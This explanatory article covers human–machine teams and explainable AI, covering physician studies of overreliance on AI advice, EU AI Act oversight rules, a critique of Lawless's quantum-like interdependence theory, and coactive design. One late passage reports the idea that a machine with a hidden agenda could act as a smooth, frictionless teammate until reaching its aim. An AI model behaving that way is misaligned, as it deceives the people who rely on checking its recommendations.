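# Human–machine teams and explainable AI: interdependence and whether a person can check a machine's recommendation

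## Human–machine teams, recommendations and explanations: the basic terms

A human–machine team is at least one person and one machine that depend on each other's work in a shared task. In many such teams, the machine proposes an answer and the person decides what to do with it, and other people rely on that person to catch the machine's mistakes. Explainable AI is the field that builds and tests ways of showing why a machine gave its answer, partly to help people catch those mistakes. Researchers usually test whether explanations help with this by giving people a mixture of right and wrong advice and recording what they do with it.

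Suppose a dermatologist has to decide whether a patient has the type of rosacea that shows mainly as redness and visible blood vessels or the type with bumps and pustules. She picks an answer, and a program then shows her a different one, with passages from medical guidelines and textbooks that seem to support it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions like this with CORA, a system they built on a language model. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or revised the first choice.

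With CORA, the physicians' share of correct answers rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. But in 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA, and in 2 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have rated them generously because the answer had already persuaded them.

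The dermatologist would need a passage that shows which of the two types is correct, or some knowledge of her own, to know that the program is wrong. A passage about the right disease is not enough because, as Chanda and colleagues point out, a source can match the topic and still lack the specific evidence that makes one answer correct rather than the other.

That knowledge may be about medicine in general or about the particular patient. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with kidney specialists and obstetricians, a chief physician distrusted a system after seeing that it prioritized cystatin C, a blood marker, contrary to conventional knowledge. Another clinician was surprised by the weight the system gave to sodium and parathyroid hormone, and saw this as a reason to consult the literature. Neither reaction shows by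 itself whether the system was right. A third clinician pointed out that the system could not register some signs at all, such as swelling or a subtle change in a patient's mental state.

### Teams and recommendations

Members of a team depend on each other, unlike a person and their equipment. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on future military teams, adopts a definition in which people and AI systems must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are tools because they have no interdependent capabilities and no shared understanding with the soldier. Several people who report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

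The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the word "teammate". He thinks it implies more than designers can deliver, and that terms such as "supertools" or "active appliances" make it clearer that the person stays in control. The National Academies committee kept the team language, arguing that calling a person and a machine a team does not make them equal in authority or responsibility. It judged, however, that a team will outperform the person or the machine alone only if the people can understand and predict the machine, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time.

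The dermatologist and CORA are a rather weak example of a team if teammates must depend on each other, because her final answer depends on CORA's but CORA would have given the same answer to any reader. Researchers call this arrangement, in which the machine advises and the person decides, a judge–advisor system. It suits experiments because the researcher can record the person's answer before and after the advice. Accounts of richer kinds of interdependence differ. William Lawless and colleagues treat it as a property of the team as a whole, while the designers of "coactive" systems treat it as something to build into the machine.

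A recommendation is a machine's proposed answer or action, which a person may accept or reject. A system that acts before anyone can object is not making a recommendation in this sense. A bare recommendation is one without an explanation. Some studies call this a "black-box" recommendation, which can be confusing because the National Academies glossary uses "black-box" for a system whose reasoning nobody can observe. Even a transparent model gives a bare recommendation if its screen displays only the answer.

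### Confirming, correcting and overriding

Checking a recommendation means finding out whether it is right and then acting on the result. A person confirms a recommendation when she establishes that it is right and keeps it. She corrects it when she finds the error and replaces it with the right answer. She overrides it when she sets it aside and acts on something else, such as her own earlier judgment or a decision to wait for another test.

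Correcting a machine's recommendation requires more knowledge than overriding it, unless there are only two possible answers and rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one. Diagnosis usually involves more than two. A radiologist who sees that the machine has misread a shadow on the liver, but does not know what the shadow is, can override the machine but cannot correct it.

A person can agree with a machine's recommendation without confirming it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to type in a diagnosis for each of 20 cases. They counted a radiologist as adhering to the machine's advice when the two diagnoses matched, and as overriding it when they did not. This clearly measures what the radiologists did, but not whether they checked the advice. A radiologist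 whose diagnosis matched may have tested the advice, copied it, or been someone who would have reached the same diagnosis without it.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is anything that accompanies a recommendation to say why the machine made it. The main kinds look quite different on a screen:

- Feature scores put a number on each input. In *Artificial intelligence for detecting acute heart failure on chest CT*, red arrows mark the features that raised the estimated likelihood of heart failure for one patient, blue arrows mark those that lowered it, and the length of each arrow gives the size of its effect.
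- Highlights mark the words or the parts of an image that weighed most. One example is a box around the suspicious area of a scan, a format that Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, showed to physicians.
- Similar past cases set the new case beside old ones. A radiologist might see an earlier scan with a known diagnosis that the system treats as typical of the same disease.
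- Counterfactuals name a change in the input that would have changed the output: "with a normal potassium level, the system would have rated this patient as low risk."
- Written rationales give reasons in prose, usually from a language model: "the pustules on the cheeks favour the second type."
- Displayed reasoning, or chain of thought, is a step-by-step text that leads up to the answer: first the findings on the scan, then the diseases that fit them, then the grounds for choosing one.

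The feature scores in the heart-failure study are Shapley values, and they have a simple arithmetic. The model's output is a sum,

log-odds of heart failure = b + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ,

where b is the model's average output and each s is the score of one feature. A score of +0.7 roughly doubles the odds and a score of −0.7 roughly halves them. The scores therefore account for the whole of the model's output. They cannot tell the reader whether the model was right to weigh the features that way.

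Systems often combine these kinds. The 33 physicians whom Wagner and Schlippe surveyed preferred a box on the image together with a written report. CORA's citations are another kind, which offers outside evidence for the answer. Written rationales and displayed reasoning are also harder to separate than the list suggests. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues for keeping displayed reasoning conceptually distinct from explanations that a system produces after the fact, but readers see both as fluent prose, and both can be wrong.

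More importantly, explanations differ in what they are about. Feature scores and highlights describe how the model's output depended on its input. A citation or a written rationale gives reasons to think the answer is true, and these may be good reasons even if they had nothing to do with how the model reached it. Spitzer and colleagues caution that language models' explanations can be unfaithful to the model's actual decision.

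A person checking a recommendation can use either sort. Evidence about the patient bears directly on whether the recommendation is right. Information about the model can reveal that it relied on something irrelevant, which is a reason for suspicion, but the person may not act on it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate. Explanations showed that the model was attending to irrelevant signs, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but they did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

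*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* reports, in its summary of the clinical literature, that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice but does not necessarily make them better at telling right advice from wrong. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, however, radiologists who were shown reasoning with a diagnosis were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those shown only the diagnosis.

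### The four outcomes

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the person either follows it or rejects it. That gives four outcomes:

| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Recommendation is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance means accepting incorrect advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses these definitions and reviews 22 experimental papers that measure these outcomes. Both are failures of checking, though overreliance gets most of the attention.

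People can over-rely on a recommendation even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each image came with a suggestion but no explanation. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build confidence in the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions and set a high error rate, so the results show how strongly wrong suggestions can sway radiologists but are little guide to how often overreliance does harm in a clinic.

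The CORA study shows why underreliance belongs in the table. In 171 decisions the physician started out wrong and CORA was right, and in 61 of these the physician did not adopt the right answer. There were only 17 decisions in which a physician gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. Both failures occurred at a rate of a little over a third, but the counts differ because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. Which failure matters more depends on how much each kind of error harms the patient, which the table does not show.

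The table also does not show how a person ended up in a given cell. Someone who accepts every recommendation without checking, from a system that is right nine times in ten, would be classed as relying appropriately nine times in ten. Raees and Papangelis therefore favour a stricter definition from earlier work, which treats appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. An experiment can detect that ability only if some of the advice is wrong and the researcher counts the right and wrong cases separately.

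Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is what a person does with a particular piece of advice, and a person can have one without the other. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) notes earlier findings that clinicians may say they are sceptical of a machine's advice and still rely on it. Questionnaire answers about whether explanations raised or lowered users' trust are therefore poor evidence of whether those users can catch an error.

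### Why checking matters in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk is a legal category that includes certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording after the amendments of July 2026.

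The article qualifies all this with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". It mentions interpretation tools without prescribing any kind of explanation, and it sets no standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

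These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Diagnostic software will often fall under the later date, because medical devices are among the regulated products. The European Union says it postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that providers were supposed to use to show compliance were late.

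## Interdependence in the work of Lawless and colleagues

William Lawless, who works on mathematics and psychology at Paine College in Georgia, argues that building a good human–machine team requires a mathematical theory of interdependence. He and three researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory connected this claim to explainable AI in an *AI Magazine* editorial, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams* (Lawless, Mittu and colleagues, 2019). The editorial introduced six articles about context, by which they mean roughly everything in a situation that influences what people perceive and do.

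Lawless and colleagues argue that events in combat and on the road can move faster than people can follow, so a machine has to compute the context and share it with its human teammates. But context depends on how the members of a team affect one another. When a sports team replaces its star with a novice, for example, the situation changes for every player. Lawless and colleagues conclude that interdependence "must be mastered mathematically" before human–machine teams can run efficiently and before anyone can explain the machine's actions to its teammates. They expect explainable AI to be "an affordance of computational context", meaning that a machine that can compute the situation it shares with people should also be able to explain its actions to them.

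The editorial gives no evidence for that last step. It reports no experiment in which people saw an explanation and used it, and Lawless and colleagues concede that what shared context means in computational terms, and whether it affects performance, is "not yet settled". A machine can also have information that it doesn't display. The self-driving Uber car detected a pedestrian seconds before its operator did but gave no alert.

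In the editorial's examples of error, the machine usually checks the person. A machine trained for a team would learn both its own job and its human teammate's, so it could take over from a train driver who is speeding, a copilot who is trying to crash the aircraft or a fighter pilot who has lost consciousness. In these cases the mistake is glaring and the remedy fairly obvious, but a dermatologist who has to choose between two types of rosacea is in a much harder position.

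### Three effects of interdependence

Lawless developed the theory in a series of later papers. Lawless, Moskowitz and Doctor (2023) state it most fully in *A Quantum-like Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human–Machine Teams*. They define interdependence as "embodied cognition", thinking that cannot easily be separated from acting in the world. This definition is unusual, and most of their argument relies on the more familiar idea that teammates depend on each other. They call the theory "quantum-like" because they borrow formulas from quantum mechanics, without claiming that a team is a quantum system. They attribute three effects to interdependence, though they describe this division as arbitrary.

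Bistability means that a situation supports two opposed readings and a person can hold only one of them at a time. Lawless and colleagues illustrate it with the drawing that looks like either two faces or a candlestick. They also apply the idea to the two sides in a courtroom, and to a person who can see herself as an individual or as a member of a team, but not as both at once. Lawless (2020), in *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, concluded that a single person or machine cannot resolve an uncertain context, and that doing so takes a debate, a competition or a conflict between at least two.

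The measurement problem is that finding out about one side of an interdependent pair reduces what one can know about the other. Lawless uses it to explain why what people report often fails to match what they do. In one of his studies, US Air Force pilots' classroom education in air combat had no correlation with how well they fought in a simulator. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human-AI Teams* (2025), a preprint that develops the same theory, represents belief and action as two arrows at right angles:

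A · B = |A| |B| cos 90° = 0.

One would also expect a zero correlation if the classes did not teach the pilots to fight. The right angle restates the finding geometrically and does not help to choose between the two explanations.

Non-factorability means that nobody can separate the contributions of a team's individual members. When a couple quarrels, for example, it may be impossible to say who is at fault without an outside judge. Lawless and colleagues treat this as the defining feature of a team and compare it to entanglement, a quantum state in which complete knowledge of a pair of particles does not include complete knowledge of each one. They cite the National Academies' report on human–AI teaming, which states that a team's performance "is not decomposable to, or an aggregation of, individual performances". They note that the report cites nothing for this sentence and infer that the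 committee had no evidence for it. They still count the sentence among the first direct evidence from outsiders for their theory, although the committee's agreement adds very little if it had no evidence.

A weaker version of the claim is surely true. If a safe opens only when two people turn their keys, neither has opened half of it, and no formula can divide the credit in a way that everyone must accept. This is common in joint work and can be explained without quantum theory. The stronger version, that information about a team's inner workings is "forever obscured to outsiders and to insiders", does not follow from this example, because someone watching the two people can still see which of them turned the wrong key.

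### From lost degrees of freedom to a trade-off

Lawless's most frequent example is a small restaurant with a cook, a waiter and a cashier. Each does a different job, and when they are busy, none of them can see what the other two see. He calls such roles orthogonal.

Suppose instead that each of the three could take any of the three jobs at any moment. There would be 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible arrangements, 21 of which would leave at least one job undone. Fixed roles allow only one arrangement, so the team has fewer degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which its parts can vary. An observer also learns less by watching it. Identifying which of 27 equally likely arrangements is in force takes about 4.75 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 27), but no information is needed when only one is possible. This is roughly what Lawless means when he writes that the best teams produce little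 information about their own structure.

Lawless then introduces two kinds of entropy. Structural entropy production (SEP) is the disorder a team generates in holding itself together, for example through quarrels over roles or members who do not fit. Maximum entropy production (MEP) is the team's greatest possible productive output. A team has limited energy, so whatever it uses on its structure is not available for its task. Lawless and colleagues compare this to hurricanes, the most powerful of which have the tightest structure around the smallest eye. Divorcing couples and companies fighting over a merger are at the other extreme. They add that a team can find out whether a new member fits only by seeing whether SEP falls after that person joins, so recruitment is a matter of trial and error.

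The mathematics is meant to turn this picture into a law. In quantum mechanics, an operator represents a quantity that one can measure, such as position. Two operators "commute" if the order in which one applies them makes no difference. Lawless and colleagues assume an operator ς for a team's structure and an operator M for its productivity, and they assume that the two do not commute because structure and productivity depend on each other:

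ςM − Mς ≠ 0.

From this they obtain

Δς · ΔM ≈ C,

where Δς is the uncertainty in the entropy that the structure produces, ΔM is the uncertainty in the entropy that the team's productive work produces, and C is a constant. For the best teams, Δς goes to zero and ΔM goes to infinity. For the worst teams, Δς goes to infinity and ΔM goes to zero. The authors use the formula to account for a long list of things, including costly divorces, failed mergers, successful spies and the weaknesses that an army reveals when someone attacks it.

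### Problems with the mathematics

The derivation in *A Quantum Model of Interdependence for Embodied Human-Machine Teams* (2023), the preprint of the article, goes wrong at its first equation. In the equation, log(SEP) goes to zero as the degrees of freedom fall to one, but in the accompanying text, SEP itself goes to zero. These conflict because log(SEP) is zero when SEP is one, and falls without limit as SEP approaches zero. The published article in *Entropy* repeats the mismatch at its third equation.

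This may be a slip of notation. In Lawless's 2020 version, which is consistent, the logarithm of the degrees of freedom goes to zero as the degrees of freedom go to one. That works if the degrees of freedom count the arrangements open to the team, as in the restaurant example. The later version puts SEP where the count should be. But the problem persists in *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human-AI Teams*, which renames the structural term "least entropy production" (LEP). In one equation, LEP must approach one in a perfectly unified team, but in a later passage it approaches zero.

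More seriously, nobody has specified the operators. A physicist who writes down an operator for position can calculate what it does to any state and which values a measurement could return. Lawless and colleagues write that ς should give an eigenvalue, which is one of those possible values, and they identify this value with the team's "design" for keeping its structural entropy low. They give no rule for getting a number from a real team, no units and no list of the states a team can be in, so no one could work out C for a hospital ward, for example.

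Lawless and colleagues are also mistaken in writing that dependent operators cannot commute. Any operator A commutes with its own square, even though the value of A completely determines the value of A². Operators for measurements on two separate particles also commute, even when the particles are entangled, so the comparison meant to explain non-decomposability gives no reason to expect a trade-off between ς and M.

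Suppose, though, that suitable operators exist and do not commute. The standard uncertainty relation is then

Δς · ΔM ≥ ½ |⟨ςM − Mς⟩|,

where the angle brackets denote an average over the state of the system. This sets a minimum for the product and leaves it free to be larger. If the minimum is 1 and Δς is 2, then ΔM could be 0.5, but it could also be 50. To replace "at least" with "approximately equal to", one needs a reason to think that teams sit close to the minimum. The 2020 article mentions a case where the product really is constant, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve with standard deviation σ, whose Fourier transform has standard deviation 1/σ. Other shapes give larger products. In the same passage Lawless quotes a textbook on signals, according to which the two widths cannot both be arbitrarily small. That is a minimum again. Neither the 2020 article nor the 2023 one contains an argument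 that teams behave like Gaussian curves, and an approximate constant would rule out a familiar kind of team, the one that is chaotic inside and erratic in its results.

Lawless and colleagues introduce ΔM as uncertainty about what a team's productive work yields, but when they later describe the best teams, they use an infinite ΔM to mean very high productivity. Under the original meaning, the best team would be the one whose output nobody can predict. A restaurant that serves forty good dinners every night would count among the worst, because its ΔM would be near zero.

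The idea behind the formula does not depend on any of this. If a team's energy is limited, then

energy for the task = total energy − energy spent on holding the team together.

This is a plausible claim about levels, and researchers could test it if they found a way to measure the terms. It also gives a finite ceiling on performance, whereas the uncertainty formula gives infinity.

There is a similar gap in the argument from entropy to non-decomposability. Lawless and colleagues point out that the entropy of a whole is at most the sum of the entropies of its parts,

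S(AB) ≤ S(A) + S(B),

and that the two sides are equal only when the parts are independent. However, ordinary information obeys the same rule. Glue two coins together so that they always land the same way up. Each coin carries one bit, and the pair also carries one bit instead of two. Entangled particles can do something that glued coins cannot, because the entropy of the pair can be lower than the entropy of either particle. For a perfectly entangled pair it is zero. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human-AI Teams* does set the joint entropy of a team to zero, but only as an assumption, chosen to match the National Academies' sentence. Nobody has measured a team and found this.

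### The evidence from organisations

In 2020 Lawless wrote that interdependence theory "has passed every test posed to it". Most of these tests are comparisons between organisations, or case studies that he interpreted after the outcome was known.

Lawless says his first successful prediction was that redundant members weaken a team. *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams* (Lawless, 2019) reported that the top oil companies and the world's top militaries keep redundancy to a minimum. The 2023 article gives the example of Exxon, which produced as much oil as the Chinese company Sinopec with an eighth as many employees. The 2020 article adds a small test with five oil companies taken from a newspaper chart. Lawless compared their share prices during the market shock of March 2020 with their revenue per employee and obtained an R² of 0.97, which is close to a perfect fit. But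 five companies is a very small sample, and a large payroll is a poor measure of redundancy, since a company may employ more people because it runs different businesses or because its government wants jobs. None of these figures measures whether two people do the same task, let alone whether they judge the same case.

Lawless also relies on a study by Cummings of 500 science teams in the database of the US National Science Foundation. As Lawless reports it, the best teams were highly interdependent and the worst were interdisciplinary, although experience reduced the disadvantage. This is his most relevant evidence, because it concerns actual teams, but its source is a 2015 workshop presentation, and Lawless and colleagues themselves call the finding about interdependence "anecdotal". The study also fits their theory less neatly than they suggest. If the best teams consist of people whose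 roles barely overlap, as the theory holds, a cardiologist and a statistician should make a better team than two cardiologists. Lawless replies that interdisciplinary teams fit together badly. But on his account a team learns whether its members fit only after they have worked together, so poor fit can explain any disappointing result but predict very little.

Another comparison is between the citizens' advisory boards at two American sites that store radioactive waste from weapons production. The board at Savannah River decides by majority vote, while the one at Hanford seeks consensus, which in practice lets a few members block a decision. Lawless (2025), in *Interdependence Exposes the Limits of Classical Team Science*, counted eight of 51 waste tanks closed at Savannah River and none of 177 at Hanford. He attributes the difference to majority rule and the debate it encourages. Lawless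 was once a member of the Savannah River board, and he later drafted the recommendation in which it pressed two federal agencies to end a dispute of almost seven years. He therefore knows the case in detail but is not a neutral observer, and the two sites may differ in many ways besides their voting rules.

The preprint on symmetry makes the boldest and weakest comparison. It estimates that Russia lost about five soldiers for each Ukrainian soldier killed, and that Hamas lost between about 21 and 43 for each Israeli soldier. It also calculates how far freer countries lead their rivals on five national measures, such as income per person and perceived corruption. The average lead is 5.68 and the sum is 28.39. The preprint compares the average with the casualty ratio for Ukraine and the sum with the ratio for Israel, without explaining why it treats the two wars differently.

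The preprint also contrasts SpaceX with Boeing. A visiting NASA engineer recalled that SpaceX employees seemed to be "pulled in different directions", and the preprint presents this as a sign of a highly productive, interdependent organisation. If SpaceX had failed, the same remark would have been a good example of high structural entropy. Without a way to measure SEP, the theory can fit either outcome.

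In Lawless's model, a perfect team gives off almost no information about its inner workings. He therefore treats the failure of social scientists to explain teams as "a key piece of evidence" for the model, though they might have failed for other reasons.

### What Lawless concedes is unfinished

In his more recent papers, Lawless is more open about the gaps. In *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, Lawless and Moskowitz (2025) recall that they began extending interdependence from human teams to human–machine teams with "more questions than answers". They write that machines that depend on each other's outputs can already coordinate without words, but that the goal of teammates who both speak and physically react to each other is "not as far along". In his 2025 conference paper, Lawless acknowledges that, under his theory, it is hard to design a team "when information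 about how the operation should be designed is missing". He expects future research to show whether he is on the right path.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a survey by other researchers, lists Lawless among those who argue that interdependence improves performance. It also cites his observation that designers of autonomous human–machine teams lack a formal mathematical foundation.

In their editorial, Lawless and Moskowitz argue that language models cannot reproduce social interaction because tools built on tensors work with separable pieces. The tensors in a language model are arrays of numbers. In quantum mechanics, two particles are not entangled if their joint state can be written as a "tensor product" of two separate states. The argument confuses these two uses of the word, since an array of numbers can also describe things that are not separable. For example, the table of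 probabilities for the glued coins, with ½ for two heads, ½ for two tails and 0 elsewhere, is an array, but it cannot be factored into one list for each coin. The argument therefore does not settle whether language models understand teams.

The 2026 papers continue in the same direction. *Toward tunable advantages of quantum-like teams*, which Lawless published in January, aims at a "mathematical physics of entropy" for organising teams of people, machines or both, and draws on three case studies and two field studies. The first case is again the dispute over the waste tanks. *"Squeezing" Quantum-like Interdependence Outweighs AI Risks, Cognitive Science Limits*, a review he posted in April, returns to squeezing. In physics, squeezing a state means reducing the uncertainty in one quantity while letting it grow in another. Some squeezed states are exactly at the minimum of the uncertainty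 relation. Showing that teams resemble these states would finally justify the approximate constant C, but it would require measurable operators.

### Consequences for checking a machine

Lawless concluded in 2020 that machines and people must explain their past actions and future plans to each other in causal terms, "however imperfectly". He did not say how good an explanation must be to let a teammate find a mistake, and he does not apply his theory to a person deciding whether a machine's recommendation is right. The consequences below are therefore inferences from his claims, and he might not accept them.

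If nobody can separate the team members' contributions, an account of the machine's part may fail to explain the team's result. This argument has some merit, since the feature scores in the heart-failure study contain nothing about the doctor who reads them. Explaining why a physician in the CORA experiment gave up a correct diagnosis requires knowing both what the program displayed and how the physician read it, and even a perfect explanation of the program would cover only the first.

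Lawless's own case studies, though, count against the strong form of non-decomposability, which would make it pointless to look for the source of any team's mistake. In 2017 the American destroyer *John S McCain* collided with a tanker, and investigators traced the accident to a sailor who had unknowingly transferred the steering from one station to another. In 1988 the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after an officer reported that the aircraft was descending, a claim the later investigation did not support. Both crews were highly interdependent, yet investigators could identify a particular contribution that was wrong in each case. A person who checks a machine's recommendation has an even easier task. She sees it on its own before it becomes part of a joint decision, so she can check whether it is right without having to divide up the credit for the result.

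If redundant members weaken a team, a second judgment on the same case seems to be a drawback. That would apply to a radiologist who rereads a scan that a program has already read, and to the two people who must separately verify a biometric match under the EU's AI Act. Yet Lawless also thinks that people handle uncertainty best through debate between opposed and evenly matched sides. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Afghanistan in August 2021, the Defense Department concluded that a "red team", a group assigned to challenge the decision, might have prevented it. Lawless and colleagues propose that a machine could help a red team challenge battlefield decisions, though they add that this needs further exploration.

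The two views are compatible if a second judge counts as redundant only when they repeat the first one's work. An opponent has a different role, so by this standard a red team is not redundant, just as a waiter is not redundant to a cook. But Lawless provides no way to tell in advance whether a second judge will be redundant. Two radiologists who read the same scan have the same role, yet one may still notice what the other missed. How often that happens depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes, which the theory leaves out. The test that Lawless and his colleagues have planned will not settle the matter either. They intend to simulate a team of three and then add a fourth member who contributes nothing to the others. They predict that the team will become less effective, but a checker who contributes nothing would not be worth having under any theory.

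In discussing deception, Lawless and colleagues warn that a spy, or a machine with a hidden agenda, should behave like the ideal teammate and cause as little friction as possible until it has achieved its aim. If so, a person cannot infer from smooth cooperation that a machine's recommendations are sound. The same applies to a machine that has no hidden agenda but gives wrong recommendations fluently and agreeably.

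Debate can also cause underreliance, because an opponent who objects to everything will object to correct recommendations. Lawless deals with this by adding a neutral audience, as in a courtroom, where two lawyers argue and a jury decides. A physician alone with a diagnostic program has no jury, so she has to both raise the objections and judge them.

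## Interdependence as a design requirement: observing, predicting and directing the machine

Lawless's theory gives little help to a designer deciding what that physician should see on her screen. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Paul Feltovich of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), with colleagues in the Netherlands and California, developed a method for such decisions called coactive design. They created it for robots that work with people. The designer works out where each partner might need the other, and then what each must be able to see, expect and change.

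*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) defines capacity as the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do a task competently alone. A partner who lacks any of these is dependent. The paper defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that partners use to manage dependencies in joint work.

Some dependencies are required, or "hard", as when a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. Others are opportunistic, or "soft", as when a partner could manage alone but does better with a warning or a progress report. Checking a recommendation is usually soft, because the program can produce a diagnosis without the dermatologist, and she helps by catching its mistakes. Johnson and colleagues suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies, but they give no figures.

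They also point out that meeting one dependency can create another. A guide dog helps a blind person navigate, but the person then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Similarly, a doctor who takes a program's advice about a rash then needs to find out when the advice is wrong.

### What the three requirements mean

The method's three central requirements are observability, predictability and directability. Johnson and colleagues applied them in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2013. Operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot in tasks such as picking up a hose and attaching it to a spigot.

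Observability means that a team member makes the relevant parts of its status visible to others, along with what it knows about the team, the task and the environment. The others must also be able to notice and interpret this information. In the IHMC team's interface, the operator placed a virtual yellow hose over the real one in the live video. When the robot's estimate of its own position drifted, the virtual hose slid away from the real one, so the operator could see the error.

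Predictability means that others can anticipate one's actions well enough to rely on them when planning their own. For example, before a robot moved its arm, one interface drew the arm in its future position, in green if the robot could reach that position and in red if it could not.

Directability is the ability to direct the behaviour of others and to be directed by them. It includes commands, suggestions and warnings. When the virtual hose drifted, the operator dragged it back into place, which corrected the robot's estimate.

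Observability, predictability and directability bear fairly directly on checking a recommendation, though Johnson and colleagues do not discuss checking in these terms. Observability helps a person find out whether the recommendation is right. Predictability helps her know when to look closely and what will happen if she accepts it. Directability lets her correct or override it. Confirming a right answer takes very little directability, so a system that is nearly always right can lack it for a long time before anyone notices.

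Observability in this sense covers explanations of the model and of the case. Feature scores show the machine's status, and a cited passage shows something it has retrieved about the task. Either may not be enough to reveal a mistake. The operator could see the virtual hose drift only because the video showed the real hose beside it.

These ideas come from ten challenges for making automation a "team player", which Gary Klein, David Woods, Bradshaw, Feltovich and Robert Hoffman published in 2004. Johnson and colleagues trace observability to the challenges of revealing one's status and intentions and of interpreting a partner's signals. Predictability was the third challenge and directability the fourth. The 2004 list required only that machines be directable, but coactive design also allows a machine to direct a person, for example by warning her.

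Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as big a problem as too little, and they tell designers to provide only as much observability, predictability and directability as the chosen relationships need.

### Interdependence analysis

To find out how much that is, the designer fills in an interdependence analysis table. The first columns break the task into subtasks and list the capacities each one requires. The next columns set out possible team arrangements, in which one partner performs the subtask and others support that partner.

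The designer then gives each partner a colour for each subtask. For a performer, green means it can do the subtask alone, yellow means it can do so but not with perfect reliability, orange means it can do only part of the subtask, and red means it cannot do it. For a supporter, green means its help makes the work more efficient, yellow means its help makes the work more reliable, orange means its help is necessary, and red means it cannot help.

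Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with an earlier robot by Terrence Fong, which could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether an obstacle was passable. A person could help with that, so the method marks both the robot and the person's support yellow. For this help to work, the person must be able to see the obstacle, the robot must reliably ask for help before it proceeds, and the answer must change what the robot does. Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. However, the robot asked only when it was uncertain, so a person had no chance to correct it when it was confident and wrong.

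The same analysis works for a recommendation. Suppose a program reads a photograph and a patient's notes, proposes one of the two types of rosacea, and sends the diagnosis on for treatment. A dermatologist reviews its work. With illustrative ratings, the table might look like this:

| Subtask | Program as performer | Dermatologist as supporter | What she must be able to see | What she must be able to change |
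|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find pustules and visible vessels in the photograph | Yellow: usually right | Yellow: can spot a misread mark | The photograph, with the marks the program counted | The list of marks |
| Take account of the patient's history | Orange: has only the notes | Orange: must supply what the notes omit | The facts the program used | Those facts, by adding or correcting them |
| Choose between the two types | Yellow: usually right | Yellow: can compare the choice with the diagnostic criteria | The criterion that separates the types, and how the program applied it | The diagnosis |
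| Send the diagnosis on for treatment | Green: can do it alone | Yellow: can stop a wrong one | The diagnosis, before it goes out | Whether it goes out |

The last row also requires predictability. She has to know that the program will wait for her answer.

Suppose the program explains itself by circling the pustules it counted, and one of them is a shaving cut. The explanation meets the observability requirement in the first row, and the dermatologist sees the mistake. If the screen offers only "accept" and "reject", she can override the diagnosis, but she cannot delete the cut and have the program reconsider, so she must find the right diagnosis herself. If the program has already sent the diagnosis on, she cannot even override it in time. A better explanation would solve neither problem. The opposite problem occurs when the program gives a recommendation without an explanation in an editable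 box, because she can change anything but cannot tell what needs changing.

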